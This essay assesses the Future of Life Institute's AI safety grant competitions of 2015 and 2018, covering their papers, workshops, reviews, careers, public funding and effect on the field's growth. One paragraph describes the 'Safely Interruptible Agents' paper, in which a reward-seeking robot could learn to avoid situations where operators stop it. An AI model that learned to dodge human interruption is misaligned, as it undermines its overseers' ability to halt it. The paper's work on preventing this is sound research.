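Only 18 of the 37 grants had a publication on the 2016 list, and five of those 18 (Fallenstein's, Ermon's, Rossi's, Russell's and Steunebrink's) accounted for almost half the entries. Three more grants had publications on the 2017 list. Of the 16 grants on neither list, four funded conferences and education and were not expected to produce papers.

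According to its annual reports, the institute spent about $6 million on AI research grants from 2015 to 2017. That is about $115,000 for each of the 52 papers, somewhat less than the cost of supporting a doctoral student for two years at the rate Open Philanthropy had in mind. The real cost per paper was higher, because many of the papers had other funders.

Counting papers also gives each one equal weight. One paper from Russell's grant made planning more efficient, which the institute said gives machines "further foresight when considering their next actions". That improves capability, which the competition's rules had excluded as a goal. By contrast, Pang Wei Koh and Liang's 2017 paper on influence functions, which identify the training examples that most affected a model's prediction, won a best paper award at ICML.

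The Future of Life Institute gave particular credit to "Safely Interruptible Agents", a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. Suppose a robot earns a point for every box it moves, and its operators stop it whenever it goes out in the rain. It may learn that going outside earns fewer points and stay indoors even on dry days. Armstrong and Orseau showed how some learning systems can disregard such interruptions when they learn, so that they don't learn to avoid or seek them.

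The institute thought that DeepMind's involvement and the press coverage had helped make control of AI a mainstream concern. But DeepMind's founders had helped organize the San Juan conference, so the company was already interested in the subject before the grant to Oxford.

### Counting the workshops

The institute's figure of 87 workshops covers every event that grantees "organized and/or participated in". Its published list includes a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos, a lecture at the physics laboratory CERN and several TEDx talks. At least three of the events took place between April and June 2015, before the institute announced the winners.

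The grants funded 15 workshops and five academic courses, according to the Future of Life Institute. MIRI organized several of the workshops, including those in its 2016 colloquium series, which drew more than 50 people from 25 institutions.

Wendell Wallach of Yale University used a $180,000 grant to bring together people who rarely met. Twenty-five of them spent three days in April 2016 at the Hastings Center, an ethics research institute in Garrison, New York. They included people from the engineering society IEEE, the US Navy's research office and the World Economic Forum. For a second meeting that autumn, the organizers invited mostly scientists, some of whom had never considered how to make autonomous machines trustworthy. They hoped these newcomers would take up the subject as a serious research agenda.

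This was field-building, and its results are hard to measure because conversations are not published. The best evidence from the time is a report on the "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" workshop, in which an organizer concluded that "a research community is coalescing nicely around these questions". The organizers were naturally inclined to think so, but researchers later held two more workshops under the same name.

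### Open Philanthropy's review

About a year and a half after the projects began, Open Philanthropy published a review of the competition, in which it avoided naming most projects but sorted many into groups.

| Open Philanthropy's judgment | Grants |
|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 |
| Promising, and unlikely to have happened without the competition | 9 |
| Policy and strategy projects, at least some of which might have happened anyway | 6 |
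| Recipients in the effective altruism community who were somewhat likely to do similar work anyway | 8 |
| Rationality training | 2 |
| No category given | 8 |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. The two grants for rationality training, worth $199,807, went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and to a summer program it ran for gifted high school students. The last row is based on the assumption that no grant belongs to two groups. If any do, Open Philanthropy left more than eight uncategorized.

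Open Philanthropy singled out only four of the 37 grants (11 percent) for their likely effect on the field. It thought nine projects were promising enough that it might have funded them itself, which is a weaker judgment. It had a reservation or no stated opinion about most of the others.

Open Philanthropy looked separately at the eight or so projects that its $1,186,000 had probably made possible. Based on their first-year reports, it judged that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The researchers wrote those reports knowing that the Future of Life Institute would use them to decide whether to renew their grants.

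Open Philanthropy was evaluating its own grant. Daniel Dewey, who gave most of the ratings, had co-written the priorities document and helped run the competition before Open Philanthropy hired him. The institute's staff also read the review before publication.

Even so, some of its conclusions are unflattering, which makes it more believable. Open Philanthropy thought it would not have funded the six policy projects itself. It estimated that its money had added relatively little to the competition's wider benefits, since the institute would have held the competition anyway. Howie Lempel, who had handled the grant, thought the results justified the money but was less sure they justified his time. Dewey had low confidence in his ratings because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

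### Students who became professors, and those who left

A field lasts if its students become professors and train students of their own. Two junior researchers connected with the grants have done this. Steinhardt teaches at Berkeley, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who developed the cooperative game as a student in Russell's group, now leads a research group on alignment at MIT.

The grants supported the projects for which Hadfield-Menell and Steinhardt became known in AI safety, though neither career depended entirely on the institute. Hadfield-Menell had a government fellowship, and Steinhardt was already advising Open Philanthropy. Each can now supervise many more students than the 2015 competition could have paid for.

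Others joined companies. Christiano and Long Ouyang went to OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar went to DeepMind. In February 2017, AI Impacts noted that several key researchers had already moved from universities and nonprofits to those two companies. It estimated that a safety researcher cost a company about $300,000 a year, including computing, as much as the institute spent in a year on six average projects.

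Deep learning is the main reason for this difference. Once neural networks became profitable, companies could offer higher salaries and far more computing power than any university. They would have recruited people with these skills even if the institute had not funded them. The moves to companies helped safety research in some ways, since Christiano and Ouyang helped develop the method that made chatbots follow instructions, but fewer people remained to teach the subject.

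The institute later supported students more directly by setting up fellowships that pay for up to five years of a doctorate, which few of the 2015 grants could have done.

### The second round in 2018

In December 2017 the institute announced another competition. It considered near-term safety research "more firmly established" by then and limited the new round to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its call for proposals, *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition*, noted that the field had grown since the first round.

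The announcement *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the ten winners and their awards. The number of applications comes from the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019).

| | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 300 | 181 |
| Money requested | About $100 million | $47 million |
| Grants | 37 | 10 |
| Money awarded | $6.7 million | $2.0 million |
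| Share of applications that succeeded | 12% | 6% |
| Average project grant | $149,000 | $200,000 |

The fall in applications does not necessarily mean that interest had declined, because the subject was narrower and some researchers had found other funders. The success rate is more informative. It halved, while the institute offered less than half as much money as before and the field had supposedly grown. Both competitions drew on Musk's $10 million gift and together used about $8 million of it.

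AI Impacts warned in 2017 that many academic grants would end in 2018, "potentially creating a funding cliff", and hoped that the new round would help researchers move to other projects. Only two of the 37 original winners, Evans and Ermon, led winning projects in that round.

Ermon may have moved toward AI safety. In 2015 he proposed more reliable methods for calculating probabilities. In 2018 he received $100,000 to study how machines could learn what people value by watching several of them interact. The second project was much closer to Russell's subject, although learning by imitation was also an active topic in ordinary AI research.

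Evans received $225,000 to test Christiano's plan, in which each version of a machine helps a person supervise the next, smarter version, according to the project abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*. The plan works only if people can divide hard problems into small, mostly independent parts. Evans proposed to test this without an advanced AI by having people play the machine's role. For example, to judge whether a long contract contradicts itself, one person might check the payment dates in two clauses while another compares two definitions, and neither would read the whole document. If people could not solve hard problems this way in groups, a machine trained on the method would probably struggle too.

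The largest awards, $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe and Marcus Hutter. Dafoe's award funded research at what became GovAI on Chinese AI policy, relations between governments and AI companies, and ways to verify international agreements. Hutter, of the Australian National University, had developed a mathematical theory of an ideal general intelligence. He proposed to extend it to machines that are part of the world they reason about, which had also been an aim of MIRI's 2015 project.

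Another project studied the race among AI developers that Bostrom had described in his paper on openness. The Anh Han of Teesside University in England received $224,747 to model which rewards and punishments would lead competing developers to keep a safety agreement. The second round continued several lines of work from the first, mostly with new people.

### Government money

The clearest effect on a public funder came from the open letter. According to Open Philanthropy, Hector Munoz-Avila, a program director at the National Science Foundation, contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell argued that a call for research on AI systems that monitor and assess themselves should include language like that in the institute's request for proposals, and the foundation included it under its existing Robust Intelligence program. Open Philanthropy concluded that professors such as Russell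 had more influence on government agencies than it had expected.

The evidence about DARPA is much weaker. Open Philanthropy thought the agency's program on "explainable artificial intelligence" might be related to the interest and publicity around the competition, but had no specific information about a connection. DARPA had its own reason to want explanations, since soldiers are unlikely to trust a system whose recommendations they cannot understand. DARPA later awarded $6.5 million through the program to an Oregon State team that included Dietterich, one of the grantees.

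According to the Future of Life Institute, the Obama administration's 2016 reports on AI cited the institute's open letters. But a government can easily cite a letter without being influenced by it, and officials had many other reasons to study AI that year.

In 2023 the National Science Foundation opened a $20 million program on the safety of systems that learn. Its topics, such as detecting unfamiliar conditions and guaranteeing safe behavior, would have fit well in the 2015 competition. Open Philanthropy paid for part of the program, so private funders were still helping to bring public money into the field eight years after that competition.

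### How large the field is now

At the end of 2016, the field was still tiny. AI Impacts found more than 50 organizations with explicit AI safety programs, but many consisted of one professor with a small grant from the Future of Life Institute. MIRI had seven research fellows. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google's Brain team had about one each.

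By 2025 the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on related subjects such as policy, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025). An earlier estimate by the same author put the 2022 numbers at 300 and 100.

Almost two-thirds of the positions in 2025 had therefore appeared within three years. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a more likely cause of that growth than a competition seven years earlier. The policy side grew fivefold over the same period, probably because governments suddenly wanted advice.

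*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* found that growth in the non-technical part of the field accelerated around 2023, but that a straight line fitted the data from 2010 to 2025 well. If growth was that steady, no single event, including the 2015 grants and the release of ChatGPT, explains much of it.

Estimates of this kind count people at organizations that describe their work as AI safety. They can easily miss professors who study robustness or verification without calling it AI safety, and the 2015 competition funded many of them. Google Scholar profiles, where researchers choose which interests to list, capture academic identity better. The number of researchers listing AI governance rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 by 2025, which suggests that the subject has become respectable.

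Publications have also grown quickly. Researchers at Georgetown University counted about four times as many AI safety papers in 2022 as in 2017, though these were still only about 2 percent of all AI papers. The growth of deep learning would have prompted much of this work even without the grants. Before the competition, researchers had found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misread it. Fuxin Li cited this problem in his 2015 grant proposal. Companies that wanted to use neural networks in cars and hospitals had to take the problem seriously.

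Professors had no grant competition for AI safety to enter in 2014, but by 2026 they could apply to several funders, and competitions had grown much larger than the one in 2015. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research, six times what the institute had awarded. That July the British government's AI Security Institute opened a £15 million fund for alignment research, with contributions from several companies and a Canadian government institute. OpenAI later joined the fund's backers.

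Universities have nevertheless lost some ground to companies since 2015, when a professor with a few students could study most of the important questions using the same methods as a company laboratory. Companies now own the most capable models and decide what outsiders may examine. Academics can still work on theory, smaller models and policy, and they train many of the people the companies hire.

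The Future of Life Institute has also shifted its focus. It still makes grants, including eight in its 2025 program, but its summer 2026 newsletters led with new laws, global governance and ratings of AI companies.

### What would have happened without the grants

The effect on spending can be estimated roughly from AI Impacts' figures. Organizations working explicitly on AI safety spent about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. AI Impacts assumed that the institute's grantees used 37 percent of their money in 2016. For all the grants except Bostrom's center, that is

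0.37 × $5.2 million ≈ $1.9 million

or 29 percent of all spending in the field that year. Spending was doubling every year, and at that rate it takes about six months to make up a loss of 29 percent. Including Bostrom's center on the same assumption raises the share to 38 percent and the delay to about eight months.

This calculation assumes that everyone else would have spent the same amount without the grants. Other funders might have replaced some of the money, which would make the delay shorter. Open Philanthropy wrote that it might have been interested in funding the nine promising projects directly if the institute had not. But it would have needed to find them first, and a public competition was a good way to do that.

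The delay could also have been longer, because the grants may have attracted people and money that do not appear in the 2016 figures. AI Impacts thought that most of the money for technical research at universities that year came through the institute. Without that money, the few professors who wanted to work on AI safety would have had few colleagues in the field and almost nobody to fund their students. Some might have chosen other subjects permanently.

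AI Impacts dated the field's rapid growth to the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, before the grants. The book gave donors and researchers a detailed argument for worrying about AI, and the priorities document cited it. It probably also made the conference and Musk's gift more likely, so some of the grants' apparent influence may be the book's. But readers whom Bostrom had convinced still needed a job or a grant to work on the problem.

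By 2016 several other developments were also helping the field grow. *Timeline of AI safety* lists, for that year, a large increase in Open Philanthropy's giving, the publication of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", more safety work at OpenAI and the opening of Russell's center. People who had attended the San Juan conference or taken part in the competition had a role in all four, so these events are hard to treat as independent of what happened in 2015.

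Dewey may be the most important connection between the institute's competition and the field's later funding. By helping to run the competition, he learned who was working on AI safety and what they needed. Open Philanthropy then put him in charge of its grants on risks from advanced AI, just as it was becoming the field's largest funder. It had made those risks a priority before the competition ended and would have hired someone for the job anyway, but another hire probably would not have already read the proposals.
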